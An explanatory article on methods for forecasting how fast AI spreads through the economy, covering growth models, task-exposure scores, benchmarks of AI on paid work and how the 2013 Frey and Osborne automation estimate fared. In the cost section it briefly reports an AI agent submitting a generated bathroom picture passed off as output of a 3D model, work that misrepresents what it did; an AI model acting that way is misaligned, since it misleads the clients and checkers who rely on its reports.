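# Forecasting how fast AI spreads through the economy: top-down and bottom-up methods compared

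## What is being forecast, and what makes a method top-down or bottom-up

People who forecast the economic effects of artificial intelligence want to know how fast an existing, still-improving technology will change what workers and firms produce. Economists call this process diffusion, the spread of a technology from first availability to widespread, intensive use in production. Since early 2023, banks, central banks, international organisations and academics have regularly published such forecasts, many of them for the United States, where the data are richest. The economist Tom Cunningham lists fourteen in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025).

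Forecasts of AI's economic effect differ widely. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over a decade, in a paper since published as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). In *GATE* (2025), the research group Epoch AI's simulation model of AI investment and the world economy, world output is growing about 30% a year by 2035 on the default settings. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he expects growth of that kind to take longer. An economy growing 2% a year doubles in 35 years. An extra 0.07 points would shorten that to 34 years, and growth of 30% a year would shorten it to under three.

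Some of that gap is disagreement about the same question, but much of it comes from forecasters answering different questions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describe growth forecasts of this kind as joint forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do and how far those systems will spread through the economy. They asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and forecasters with strong track records to predict US growth under three scenarios of AI progress. The scenarios specified only capabilities, and they warned respondents that regulation, social norms or trouble with integration could limit actual use. The experts' disagreement about the long run was mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive, though a survey of opinions can't show who is right.

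### From a capable model to a number in the statistics

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide AI's spread through the economy into four stages: developers build models, companies turn them into products, users learn to work with the products, and organisations and laws adapt. It helps to use more stages when comparing forecasts, because whether a firm uses AI is a different fact from how much it uses it, and output can rise without the increase appearing in official statistics. The seven stages below show how this might look in an accounting firm.

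| Stage | In an accounting firm | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A language model can assign a transaction to the right account | Tests of models |
| Product | Accounting software includes the model and connects it to clients' ledgers | Product releases |
| Use | One accountant tries it, and the firm can now call itself an adopter | Surveys of firms and workers |
| Intensity | Staff run most transactions through it every day | Hours, tasks or spending |
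| Reorganisation | Junior staff move from data entry to checking and advising | Case studies, job records |
| Output | The firm serves more clients, or the same clients in fewer hours | Company accounts |
| Statistics | Official figures show higher output per hour in accounting | National accounts |

Real accountants have moved partway down this table. CFO Brew (2025), a trade newsletter, reported on a study by researchers at MIT and Stanford, who surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized companies. Accountants who used generative AI managed 55% more clients a week, moved 8.5% of their time from routine work to higher-level tasks, and finished the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. But the number of unique clients overall did not differ significantly, perhaps because the accountants were attending to the same clients more often.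 Since nobody assigned the tools at random, some of the gap may also reflect differences between accountants who choose to use them and those who don't.

Even if all of the gains are real, managers still have to decide what an accounting department should look like when the data entry is gone, a question that MIT Sloan's account of the research leaves for future work. If clients pay the same fee for better and earlier books, the firm's revenue doesn't change, and national statisticians will record an improvement only if they adjust for quality. We could therefore infer very little about the accounting industry's output from a correct forecast that "most accountants will use AI by next year", and even less from a correct forecast that AI will be able to do bookkeeping.

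A similar break occurs between model and product. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hardly any ChatGPT users had tried OpenAI's "thinking" models nearly a year after their release. Use jumped when GPT-5 introduced a switch that selected them automatically. In a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan warns that evaluating a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful.

The AI company Anthropic has directly measured the gap between what language models can do and what they are used for. In ratings published in 2023, researchers judged that language models could speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations. Work-related use of Anthropic's own model, Claude, covered 33%. The true gap is probably smaller, because the 33% leaves out every other company's models and gives only half weight to uses where AI assists a person instead of doing the task. But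 some gap clearly exists; for example, the researchers judged that a language model could speed up authorising prescription refills, and Anthropic had never seen Claude do it. The company lists legal constraints, software requirements and human checking among the likely reasons for such gaps.

Even when workers use AI, their pay and hours may not change. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found no effect on workers' earnings or recorded hours two years after adoption and could rule out effects larger than 2%. *AI Diffusion to Low- and Middle Income Countries* (2024) treats productivity gains as an expected result of diffusion, not a measure of it.

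Forecasters can also be right about one stage and wrong about another. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote an essay predicting the next five years of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate but say his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong in direction. They say he has conceded that the social predictions were wrong.

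These gaps may still be short. A speaker on an Epoch AI podcast argued that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks have not appeared. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) raises the possibility that AI will speed its own adoption by automating compliance work and regulatory paperwork, which electricity could not do. Both could be true, but a forecaster who works from capability to output still has to estimate how long each step in between takes, even if the answer is almost no time.

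### Where the inference starts

A bottom-up method starts from tasks, workers or firms and adds them up to cover the whole economy. A top-down method starts from an aggregate, such as the adoption history of an earlier technology or a model of total output, and infers what happens inside it.

Two of the four main methods are bottom-up. In exposure studies, researchers go through lists of the tasks in each job and judge which ones AI could do or substantially speed up. In adoption surveys, statisticians and pollsters ask firms and workers whether they use AI and, in the better surveys, how much. The other two methods, adoption curves and growth models, are top-down. Forecasters who use adoption curves assume that AI will spread roughly as electricity or the personal computer did, usually along an S-curve that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. Growth modellers write equations for the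 output of the whole economy in which machines take over a rising share of the work.

The methods address different rows of the table above. Exposure studies deal with capability, surveys cover use and sometimes intensity, adoption curves estimate when use will happen, and growth models deal with output. Many errors in this field come from applying a number from one row to another without justifying the step.

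Both top-down and bottom-up methods can use tasks. In GATE, tasks are points on a line running from easy to hard, and Epoch AI does not specify which real job any point belongs to. The model uses investment to calculate computing power, computing power to calculate the share of tasks AI can handle, and that share to calculate world output. It is top-down because nobody observed those tasks. Acemoglu also ends with a single figure, for a national economy, but his method is bottom-up because he starts with task-level estimates of exposure and cost savings. GATE also goes from capability to output almost in one step. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, explain that full automation in the model means the point at which AI could perform every task, not the point at which it does. They accept that critics have a case for objecting to the lack of an explicit diffusion stage.

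Many published forecasts are hybrids, usually because exposure studies don't estimate when adoption will happen and forecasters have to get the timing from elsewhere. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, did this in its 2025 projection, which Cunningham summarises. Its analysts estimate that generative AI could substantially affect 40% of US GDP. They assume that firms will eventually find it profitable to automate 23% of the exposed tasks, and that doing so currently saves about 25% of labour costs. Multiplying these three figures gives a saving of about 2.3% once everybody has adopted the technology. Based on the history of older technologies, they assume that 40 to 50% of workers will be using generative AI by the end of its first decade, which cuts the ten-year gain to roughly 1%. Penn Wharton's own figure for 2035 is 1.5%, presumably because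 its analysts also let the savings and the affected share of the economy grow over time. The forecast therefore combines a task-based estimate of the effect's size with timing based on older technologies, and an error in either directly affects the result.

Goldman Sachs's economists also combined the two approaches in 2023. They scored work activities for exposure, then used the history of earlier productivity booms, which by their reading begin about twenty years after the breakthrough, when around half of businesses have adopted the technology. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, combines exposure and task-level gains with assumed adoption rates in a model of many industries. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used both approaches separately. They estimated 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year from analogies with electricity and the digital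 boom of the 1990s, and a median of 0.68 from a task-based calculation. Separate estimates are more informative than a blend because readers can see how much the result depends on the method.

Surveys of expert opinion, like the one by Karger and colleagues, aren't a fifth method in this sense, because each respondent may have reasoned from tasks, history, a model or a hunch.

### Productivity, levels and growth rates

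Forecasters use two measures of productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it leaves out gains that come from giving workers more equipment. For the same scenarios, the OECD's 2024 forecast for the United States is 0.25 to 0.6 points a year in TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 in labour productivity. The two ends of the range of forecasts, Acemoglu's 0.07 points and GATE's 30%, also measure different things. Acemoglu's figure is for TFP, while GATE's is growth in total output. GATE holds TFP constant, and its growth comes from adding AI workers and capital.

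US GDP has grown about 3% a year since 1947 and productivity about 2%, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. Writers on AI often use "percent" both for adding one percentage point to 2% growth, which gives 3%, and for raising that growth rate by one percent, which gives 2.02%. GATE's 30% is the total growth rate, not AI's addition to it. Cunningham's table enters the full 30% as excess growth, but a fair comparison would first subtract the roughly 3% by which the world economy has been growing anyway.

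Whether a forecaster expects a level effect or a growth effect makes a much bigger difference. A level effect lifts the economy onto a higher path, after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect keeps the rate itself higher, usually because AI speeds up invention. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek worked through both in 2023. In their example, generative AI makes people who do cognitive work 30% more productive, and cognitive work is about 60% of the economy. Multiplying the two gives a level effect of 18%, which they spread over ten years. Their more ambitious scenario also adds one percentage point to annual growth permanently. If productivity starts at 100 and grows 1.5% a year without AI, as they assume, it reaches about 135 after twenty years. With the level effect it reaches 159, and with both effects 193, and the gap between the last two keeps widening.

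During the ten years of the lift, though, a level effect looks just like faster growth, so one forecast can be summarized in two very different ways. Penn Wharton projects that AI will leave US productivity and GDP 1.5% higher by 2035, nearly 3% higher by 2055 and 3.7% higher by 2075. Cunningham divides the first figure by ten and reports 0.15 percentage points a year. Karger and colleagues look at the long run and report less than 0.04, roughly the average over the projection's last twenty years. Both figures are valid, but they cover different periods, and an annual figure for a level effect is hard to interpret without knowing which years it covers. AI Frontiers notes that earlier general-purpose technologies, those used across most industries that improve over time and prompt further inventions, mostly raised growth only temporarily.

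### Dates and scores

Forecasting methods differ in whether they produce a date or assume one. An exposure study on its own produces no date. Goldman Sachs's economists projected just under 1.5 points of extra US productivity growth a year over a ten-year period "following widespread business adoption", so the ten years start whenever that adoption happens. Adoption curves produce dates, provided the forecaster has the right curve and the right ceiling. GATE also produces dates, but they depend heavily on how much computation it would take to train an AI that can do every task. Epoch AI allows a range from 10^33 to 10^41 operations for that input, and the choice of a value within this hundred-million-fold range can change which decade the model forecasts.

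It also matters whether a forecast can be scored, which requires a named quantity, a unit and a deadline. Most of the forecasts above are harder to score because they give growth relative to a world without AI, which nobody will ever observe. US productivity growth varies from year to year by far more than 0.07 points, for many reasons, so a large boom could cast doubt on Acemoglu's estimate, but a decade without one could not confirm it precisely. Bold forecasts are easier to prove wrong. GATE's default run has output growing 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI describes the model's results as conditional forecasts, not its own expectations. That is a reasonable way to describe a model's results, but it means a miss can always be blamed on the conditions.

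Researchers have rarely scored these methods' forecasts against outcomes. The technical paper for *GATE* lists comparisons of models' predictions with their past performance among the work that economists of AI do too little of, and it predicts that the shortage will last. A useful score also has to compare a forecast with a simple alternative. Anthropic notes that the US government's forecasts of job growth by occupation have been right about direction but have added little to what a straight line through past trends would have given. None of the AI forecasts on Cunningham's list has reached the end of its period yet, so any track record has to come from older forecasts made with the same methods about other technologies.

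## Scoring which tasks AI can do

Most bottom-up forecasts of AI's economic effect start from an exposure score, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or substantially speed up. Researchers estimate this share by making thousands of judgments about tasks on a government list. Changing how they make those judgments can move tens of millions of workers into or out of the "exposed" group.

### From a task list to a percentage

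The list of tasks usually comes from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes around a thousand occupations and the tasks people do in each. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study led by OpenAI researchers. The study assessed whether access to a language model would let an average worker finish each of 19,265 O*NET tasks in half the time or less, at the same quality. GPT-4 rated every task. To cover the same tasks, human raters scored O*NET's 2,087 broader work activities and some of the individual tasks.

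A task counts as directly exposed if a chatbot alone can halve the time it takes. It counts as exposed with added software if halving the time would require a product that someone could build on top of the model, such as a tool that searches a company's own files. Tasks that need image tools also go in this group. All other tasks count as unexposed.

The researchers then choose how much credit to give tasks that need added software. Eloundou and colleagues give these tasks no credit for a lower bound, half credit for their main measure and full credit for an upper bound, reasoning that added software requires more investment. To score an occupation, they average its task scores, counting tasks that O*NET labels "core" twice as much as "supplemental" ones.

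The table below does this for a simplified version of a lawyer's job. Writing briefs and presenting cases are real O*NET tasks, and their ratings are the ones GPT-4 gave. The other three tasks, their ratings and the choice of core tasks are made up to keep the arithmetic short.

| Task | Weight | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Write legal briefs and file appeals | 25% (core) | Exposed with added software |
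| Present cases to judges and juries | 25% (core) | Exposed with added software |
| Explain a law to a client by letter | 25% (core) | Directly exposed |
| Check contracts for errors | 12.5% | Directly exposed |
| Visit a disputed property | 12.5% | Unexposed |

The lawyer's score is 37.5% if only directly exposed tasks count, 62.5% if software-dependent tasks get half credit, and 87.5% if they get full credit.

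A national figure requires another set of weights. Suppose an economy consists of this lawyer and three dishwashers, an occupation in which neither GPT-4 nor the human raters found any exposed tasks. Weighted by employment, the economy's exposure is the lawyer's 62.5% divided by four, or about 16%. If the lawyer earns $150,000 and each dishwasher $30,000, the lawyer also receives 62.5% of all wages, and the wage-weighted figure is 39%. Employment weights suit questions about how many people AI might affect, and wage weights suit questions about output, because pay roughly reflects the value of the work. The choice matters in the real economy too, since Eloundou and colleagues found that better-paid occupations are generally more exposed.

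"GPTs are GPTs" is best known for estimating that about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models, and that 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. Both figures count a task as half exposed if the model would need additional software to help with it. The human ratings put only 3% of workers in that second group if such tasks count as unexposed, and 49% if they count as fully exposed.

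GPT-4 and the human raters agreed closely on the share of tasks directly exposed, about 15%, but much less on which tasks those were. Their ratings matched for 81% of tasks, but two raters who each picked 15% at random would match for about 75%. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22, though it rose to 0.65 when software-dependent tasks were counted as fully exposed. The human raters knew language models well but mostly weren't told which occupation an activity belonged to. Eloundou and colleagues say that better labels would have to come from people who know the jobs.

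### Judging whole jobs and matching patents

A decade earlier, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had scored whole occupations instead of tasks, in *The Future of Employment* (2013). With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked the 70 occupations they felt surest about and read the O*NET description of each. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

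Frey and Osborne extended these labels to 702 occupations with a statistical classifier. They used nine O*NET ratings of job requirements they expected to be hard to automate, including finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. The classifier learned how these ratings related to the 70 labels, then calculated a probability of automation for each occupation. Jobs with similar ratings got similar probabilities, and a job quite unlike any of the 70 would get one near 50%. They reported that 47% of US employment was in occupations with a probability above 70%.

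To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne repeatedly trained it on half of their hand labels and had it predict the other half. It scored 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. But this test only shows that their labels followed a consistent pattern, and the classifier could score well even if the labels were wrong.

To avoid relying on expert judgment about what AI can do, the economist Michael Webb used patents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2019). He extracted pairs of verbs and nouns, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from the titles of AI patents and looked for similar pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. An occupation gets a high score if many of its tasks resemble patented inventions. But a patent isn't evidence that the invention works well or that anyone sells it.

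These designs can rank the same jobs in opposite orders. Frey and Osborne gave dishwashing as an example of a job more open to automation than public relations, because it requires little social intelligence. Eloundou and colleagues' human raters scored public relations specialists at 81% and dishwashers at zero. The rankings differ partly because Frey and Osborne considered robots as well as software, while Eloundou and colleagues considered only language models and products built on them. A forecaster who uses a study's scores therefore also adopts its definition of AI.

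### Scores from observed use

Researchers at AI companies can also score tasks using records of what people do with chatbots. In *Working with AI* (2025), Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft matched 200,000 anonymised conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot to O*NET work activities. They separated what the user was trying to do from what the AI did. If somebody asks how to print a document, the user is trying to operate office equipment and the AI is teaching. An occupation's score depends on how often its activities came up, how often the AI completed them and how much of each activity the AI could cover.

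Anthropic publishes similar data for Claude in its Economic Index and turns the conversations into task scores. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), a task scores above zero only if it appears at least 100 times in the data and Eloundou and colleagues' study rated it at least half exposed. The score runs from 0.5, if people only used Claude as an assistant, to 1, if they handed the work over to it. Only 7.6% of the roughly 17,000 tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched to this data score above zero.

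Usage data are better evidence than opinions of whether AI is useful for a task, but a score of zero may only mean that workers use another company's model or haven't tried one yet. Anthropic's filter also assigns zero to any task that GPT-4 rated unexposed in 2023, however much people use Claude for it, so mistakes in those ratings carry over into data that look independent of them.

### Why the 2023 scores age

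The 2023 rubric described a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no information about the past year unless the user supplied it. Raters had to treat summarising a longer document, or looking up a recent fact, as needing added software. Both are now ordinary chatbot features, so some ratings would now be wrong even if the raters had applied the rubric perfectly.

Economists were still using the 2023 scores in employment research in 2026. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) complain in *AI Exposure Scores* that people who use the scores don't always mention the original study's caveats. The scores are also hard to apply to other countries. Researchers studying Denmark had to restrict their analysis to occupations that matched cleanly between the American and international job classifications.

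Giving the 2023 rubric to a newer model doesn't solve the problem. Lund and colleagues describe a replication in which Yin and colleagues had ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 rate tasks with it. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models. Their ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work.

Mouchel and colleagues re-estimated the scores more thoroughly. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rated all 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks in a newer version of O*NET. The new rubric assumes an AI agent that can browse the web, fill in forms, edit spreadsheets and manage email. The models also received relevant news, research and survey data on working conditions. They had to break each task into parts and rate it by the part that takes up most of the worker's time. The researchers published one set of scores that weights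 the seven models equally and another that weights them to fit Claude use more closely.

After three years of progress, six of the seven models rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had. But they put only 12 to 24% of tasks in the group that needs added software or image tools, compared with 41% in the 2023 ratings. Some tasks moved from that group to directly exposed, but more moved to unexposed because the models rated any software as unlikely to halve the time they take. The number of workers who count as exposed therefore depends mainly on how much weight that group gets. The table shows millions of US workers in occupations that score above 50%.

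| Credit for tasks needing added software | 2023 scores | 2026 scores, equal average | 2026 scores, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

For example, in the scores fitted to Claude use, the simplified lawyer's task of writing briefs moves up to directly exposed, and presenting cases in court moves down to unexposed. If nothing else changes, the lawyer scores 62.5% regardless of how much credit added software gets. That is much higher than the old score with no credit, much lower than the old score with full credit, and the same as the old score with half credit.

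Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit to give. This seems right for an index of what AI can do today, where the answer is a matter of definition. Forecasters, however, need to know how likely somebody is to build the software by the date they are forecasting for, a question that has an answer, though it is hard to estimate.

The 2026 scores also have weaknesses. With the equal average at half credit, removing the extra information and the instruction to split up tasks raises the number of workers above the line from 39 million to 69 million, so the wording and contents of the prompt matter about as much as anything else. The seven models are also fairly small and may underrate what larger ones can do. People were already using Claude for about one in eight of the tasks that the version fitted to Claude use moved from "needs added software" to "unexposed". This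 isn't necessarily a contradiction, because AI can be useful without halving the time a task takes. Critical care nurses, for example, can use it to document a patient's history. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean that AI has no use in a task.

### Testing AI on paid work

A more direct way to find out whether AI can do a task is to give it the task. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses assignments from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Epoch AI describes the full set as 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations, with outputs such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. An expert in the field compares the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

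In the 2025 paper, the best models were approaching the quality of the experts' work. In updated results, the top model won or tied about 74% of the comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the newest leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, with 1866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, so they rank models against each other and don't give a success rate against professionals. On the usual Elo scale, a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of the time.

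AI does much worse on the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's page on the index, it includes 240 projects representing over 6,000 hours of professional work and more than $140,000 in value, or about 25 hours and $580 per project. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's.

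The best agent managed this for 2.5% of projects in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest results as 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Clark (2026) covered the update in July in *Import AI 464* and gave 16.1% for Fable 5, so the Center seems to have revised the figure slightly. Part of the rise comes from better models, and part from the testers giving the agents stronger tools and adding a second agent that criticises the work before the first one hands it in.

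Both benchmarks compare AI with paid professionals, but the success rate is near 74% on GDPval and near 16% on the freelance projects. The models and dates differ, but the difference in tasks probably matters more. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing office files, while many of the freelance projects require the agent to operate specialised software for 3D modelling, video or sound. Job length doesn't explain the failures, because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects took humans longer. It also found that current models can finish some digital art in minutes but can't reliably transcribe music.

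Neither set of tasks is a representative sample of work, so neither percentage can be read as an estimate of how much of the economy AI could automate. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the tasks in both are well defined and fairly self-contained. Even a perfect score would not show that AI could do a whole digital job, which also involves working out what the client wants and dealing with what goes wrong.

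### Cost, law and the rest of the job

An exposure score counts a task whether or not automating it would save any money. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Maja Svanberg and colleagues at MIT identified tasks that computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, could do. For each one, they estimated the cost of building and running a system accurate enough for the task and compared it with the wages a firm would save.

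Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients is about 6% of a baker's work, so a camera system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. A bakery chain could spread the same cost over many more bakers. Across the US economy, they found that only about 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks exposed to AI was for tasks that firms would find worth automating at the costs of the time.

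Acemoglu later used this 23% in his productivity estimate, which covers AI generally. The figure may be too low for language models, because a vision system of that period had to be trained for each task, while one chatbot can write letters for both a bakery and a law firm with no extra training. But connecting a chatbot to a firm's own records still has a fixed cost that a small firm may not recover.

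Reliability also affects cost. On the Remote Labor Index, the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, and the average project was worth about $580. Roughly five out of six attempts fail, so if every attempt used the whole budget, each acceptable project would cost about $950, not counting the cost of checking the work. The true figure is lower because not every attempt reaches the cap. Checking can also take real work. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have noticed that the picture didn't come from it. The Center tried using an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%.

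Legal limits hardly affect the scores either. One worked example in the 2023 rubric is an allergist prescribing medication. The recommended rating is "exposed with added software", even though a human still has to make the final decision, according to the explanation. A law that required a doctor to approve every prescription could stop a clinic from automating the task without changing the task's score.

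Adding up separately rated tasks also assumes that a job is the sum of its tasks. Eloundou and colleagues point out that some tasks can't start until others are finished, and that a task list may omit unstated skills. They write that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if occupations don't really break down into tasks. A lawyer who drafts a brief in half the time still has to wait for the same court date. How much the client gains depends on how the lawyer uses the spare hours, which O*NET doesn't record.

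Eloundou and colleagues decline to predict when firms will adopt language models. Frey and Osborne, by contrast, wrote that their 47% of jobs might be automatable within "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the most automatable jobs going first. But they asked only whether machines could do a job, and none of the nine ratings they fed into the classifier concerns time.

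## How earlier exposure forecasts turned out

In September 2013, Frey and Osborne published an estimate that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation within one or two decades. The first decade has passed, and the second ends in 2033. That is long enough for an initial assessment, but the result depends on what they meant by the 47%.

### What the 47% meant

Frey and Osborne estimated what was technically possible. They said they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", since that would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance. But they wrote that computers were likely to replace most transport and logistics workers and most office support staff in a first wave.

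Many readers took the 47% as a forecast of job losses. The technology think tank ITIF, in *Oops* (2022), described it as an estimate that technology would probably eliminate 47% of US jobs over twenty years, and criticised it for not coming true. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, list studies that used the same scores to predict job losses in other countries, including Australia, Germany, Japan and South Africa.

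Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, objected to this reading. "Our study wasn't even a prediction," they wrote, adding that it did not estimate how fast automation would happen. They compared it to a hypothetical estimate from 1900, when over 40% of the workforce was in agriculture, a share that is now below 2%. But Frey also told the New Statesman he was confident it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

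Other researchers got much lower numbers. A group at the University of Mannheim estimated that 9% of US jobs were at high risk. The OECD put the figure at 14% across its member countries and 10% for the United States. Both estimates are still based on the labels that Frey and Osborne's experts gave to 70 occupations, but they use survey data on individual workers, on the theory that people in the same occupation do different tasks. Frey and Osborne doubt that workers in the same occupation, such as truck drivers, differ enough to explain the gap between their 47% and the OECD's 14%. Coelli and Borland, who are otherwise critical of Frey and Osborne, also doubt that such differences explain the 9%. They think the Mannheim figure is low mainly because the survey sorts workers into only 39 broad occupation groups, which hides differences between the occupations in each group.

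The choice of cut-off matters about as much as the method. Coelli and Borland calculate that lowering the cut-off from 70% to 50% would have put 64% of workers in the high-risk group, and raising it to 90% would have put 31% there.

### Employment since 2013

At least four groups have compared automation scores with later changes in employment. ITIF and Coelli and Borland tested Frey and Osborne's scores on US data. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) tested the OECD's own scores in 21 countries. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, is the most recent comparison.

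| Check | Period | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland | 2013–18 | 701 US occupations | Employment grew 7.4% in high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the rest |
| ITIF | 2013–21 | US occupations | Correlation of 0.26 between risk and job loss |
| OECD | 2012–19 | 38 occupation groups in 21 countries | Employment grew 6% in the riskier half and 18% in the other half |
| Broady and colleagues | 2019–24 | 70 US occupations | Employment changed by −3% in high-risk, −6% in moderate-risk and +8% in low-risk occupations |

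The 47% estimate failed as a forecast of job losses in its first decade. The US economy added 16 million jobs in the nine years after the paper came out, and only Broady and colleagues found a fall in the high-risk group, over a period that includes the pandemic. A US government study, *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (Handel, 2022), also found little evidence of dramatic trends in jobs that people consider very vulnerable to AI and robots. It compared employment in 11 such occupations in 2008 and 2018, according to the summary *AI Hasn’t Been So Bad for Jobs*.

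The scores did better as a ranking, since employment was weaker in riskier jobs in all four checks. But the relationship is weak. A correlation of 0.26 means that risk accounts for about 7% of the variation between occupations, and in Coelli and Borland's data it accounts for 2.4%. Employment of insurance underwriters, the highest-risk occupation on ITIF's list, grew by 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, the lowest-risk, shrank by 8.9%. In the OECD's data, employment of food preparation assistants, the riskiest group, grew faster than that of any other group except IT professionals.

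Coelli and Borland also checked whether Frey and Osborne's probabilities added anything to what economists already knew. Since 2003, labour economists have sorted jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are manual or cognitive. Between 2013 and 2018, employment in routine cognitive jobs, mostly in offices and sales, grew by about 1%, compared with 11 to 12% in the other three groups. Used alone, the probabilities predict growth 6.6 percentage points lower for an occupation at 100% than for one at 0%. Once Coelli and Borland account for the older categories, that gap shrinks to 2.7 points, which could easily be chance. The probabilities seem to have worked mainly because they were high for routine office jobs, which economists already expected to do badly.

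Part of the problem is the 70 hand labels. Frey and Osborne's experts labelled accountants and auditors fully automatable, although the occupation's official task list includes interviewing workers and advising management on changes. The scores also conflict with Frey and Osborne's theory that jobs requiring dexterity would be hard to automate, because those jobs tend to have higher scores. The theory may have been more accurate than the scores. Jobs that need the least dexterity and perception grew about 6 points less than jobs in the middle third, although this result is only just statistically significant.

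The 70 occupations in the Chicago Fed figures come from the top and bottom of Microsoft's ranking of jobs by how much its Copilot chatbot can help with them, so they aren't a representative sample. The averages also count small and large occupations equally. Employment of fashion models, a small occupation, rose by 131%, and without it the high-risk average would be about −6%, the same as the moderate-risk one. Employment of telemarketers fell the most, by 51%. Average wages rose more in the high-risk group (26%) than in the low-risk group (22%).

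### The authors' reassessment

Frey and Osborne returned to the subject in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, in *Generative AI and the future of work* (2024). *‘Generative AI is not yet an automation technology’* (Meyer, 2023), an article based on the draft and a call with Frey, reports that they declined to give a new headline figure. They thought the obstacles to automation they had identified a decade earlier still applied. In their view, AI could not replace meeting people in person, worked best in structured environments such as automated warehouses, and, in Frey's words, was suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs". They expected it to make many jobs easier to enter, which could lower wages through competition, as Uber had lowered those of taxi drivers, without eliminating that many jobs. In a statement from the Oxford Martin School, Frey said he expected the obstacles to last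 for the foreseeable future unless there were major breakthroughs.

Some of these forecasts are already out of date. Broady and colleagues argue that generative AI has overcome earlier doubts about machine creativity and narrowed the gap with people in social skills. They cite Spotify's announcement that most of its developers no longer need to write their own code, and a 2025 study in which several language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, against 56% for people. They are more cautious about jobs that depend heavily on responding to other people's emotions.

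### Who uses AI

Employment data can't show whether the scores identified the jobs in which people would use AI, because a worker can use AI every day and keep the job. The Chicago Fed's tables allow a rough check. Of the 16 occupations that Frey and Osborne rated low-risk, 12 are near the top of Microsoft's ranking, including writers, editors, mathematicians and political scientists. Only 15 of the 36 high-risk occupations rank that high. Frey and Osborne gave roofers a 90% probability of automation, but Copilot can do almost nothing for them. The scores were a poor guide to where chatbots would be useful, though this doesn't refute them for manual work, because Frey and Osborne also had robots in mind.

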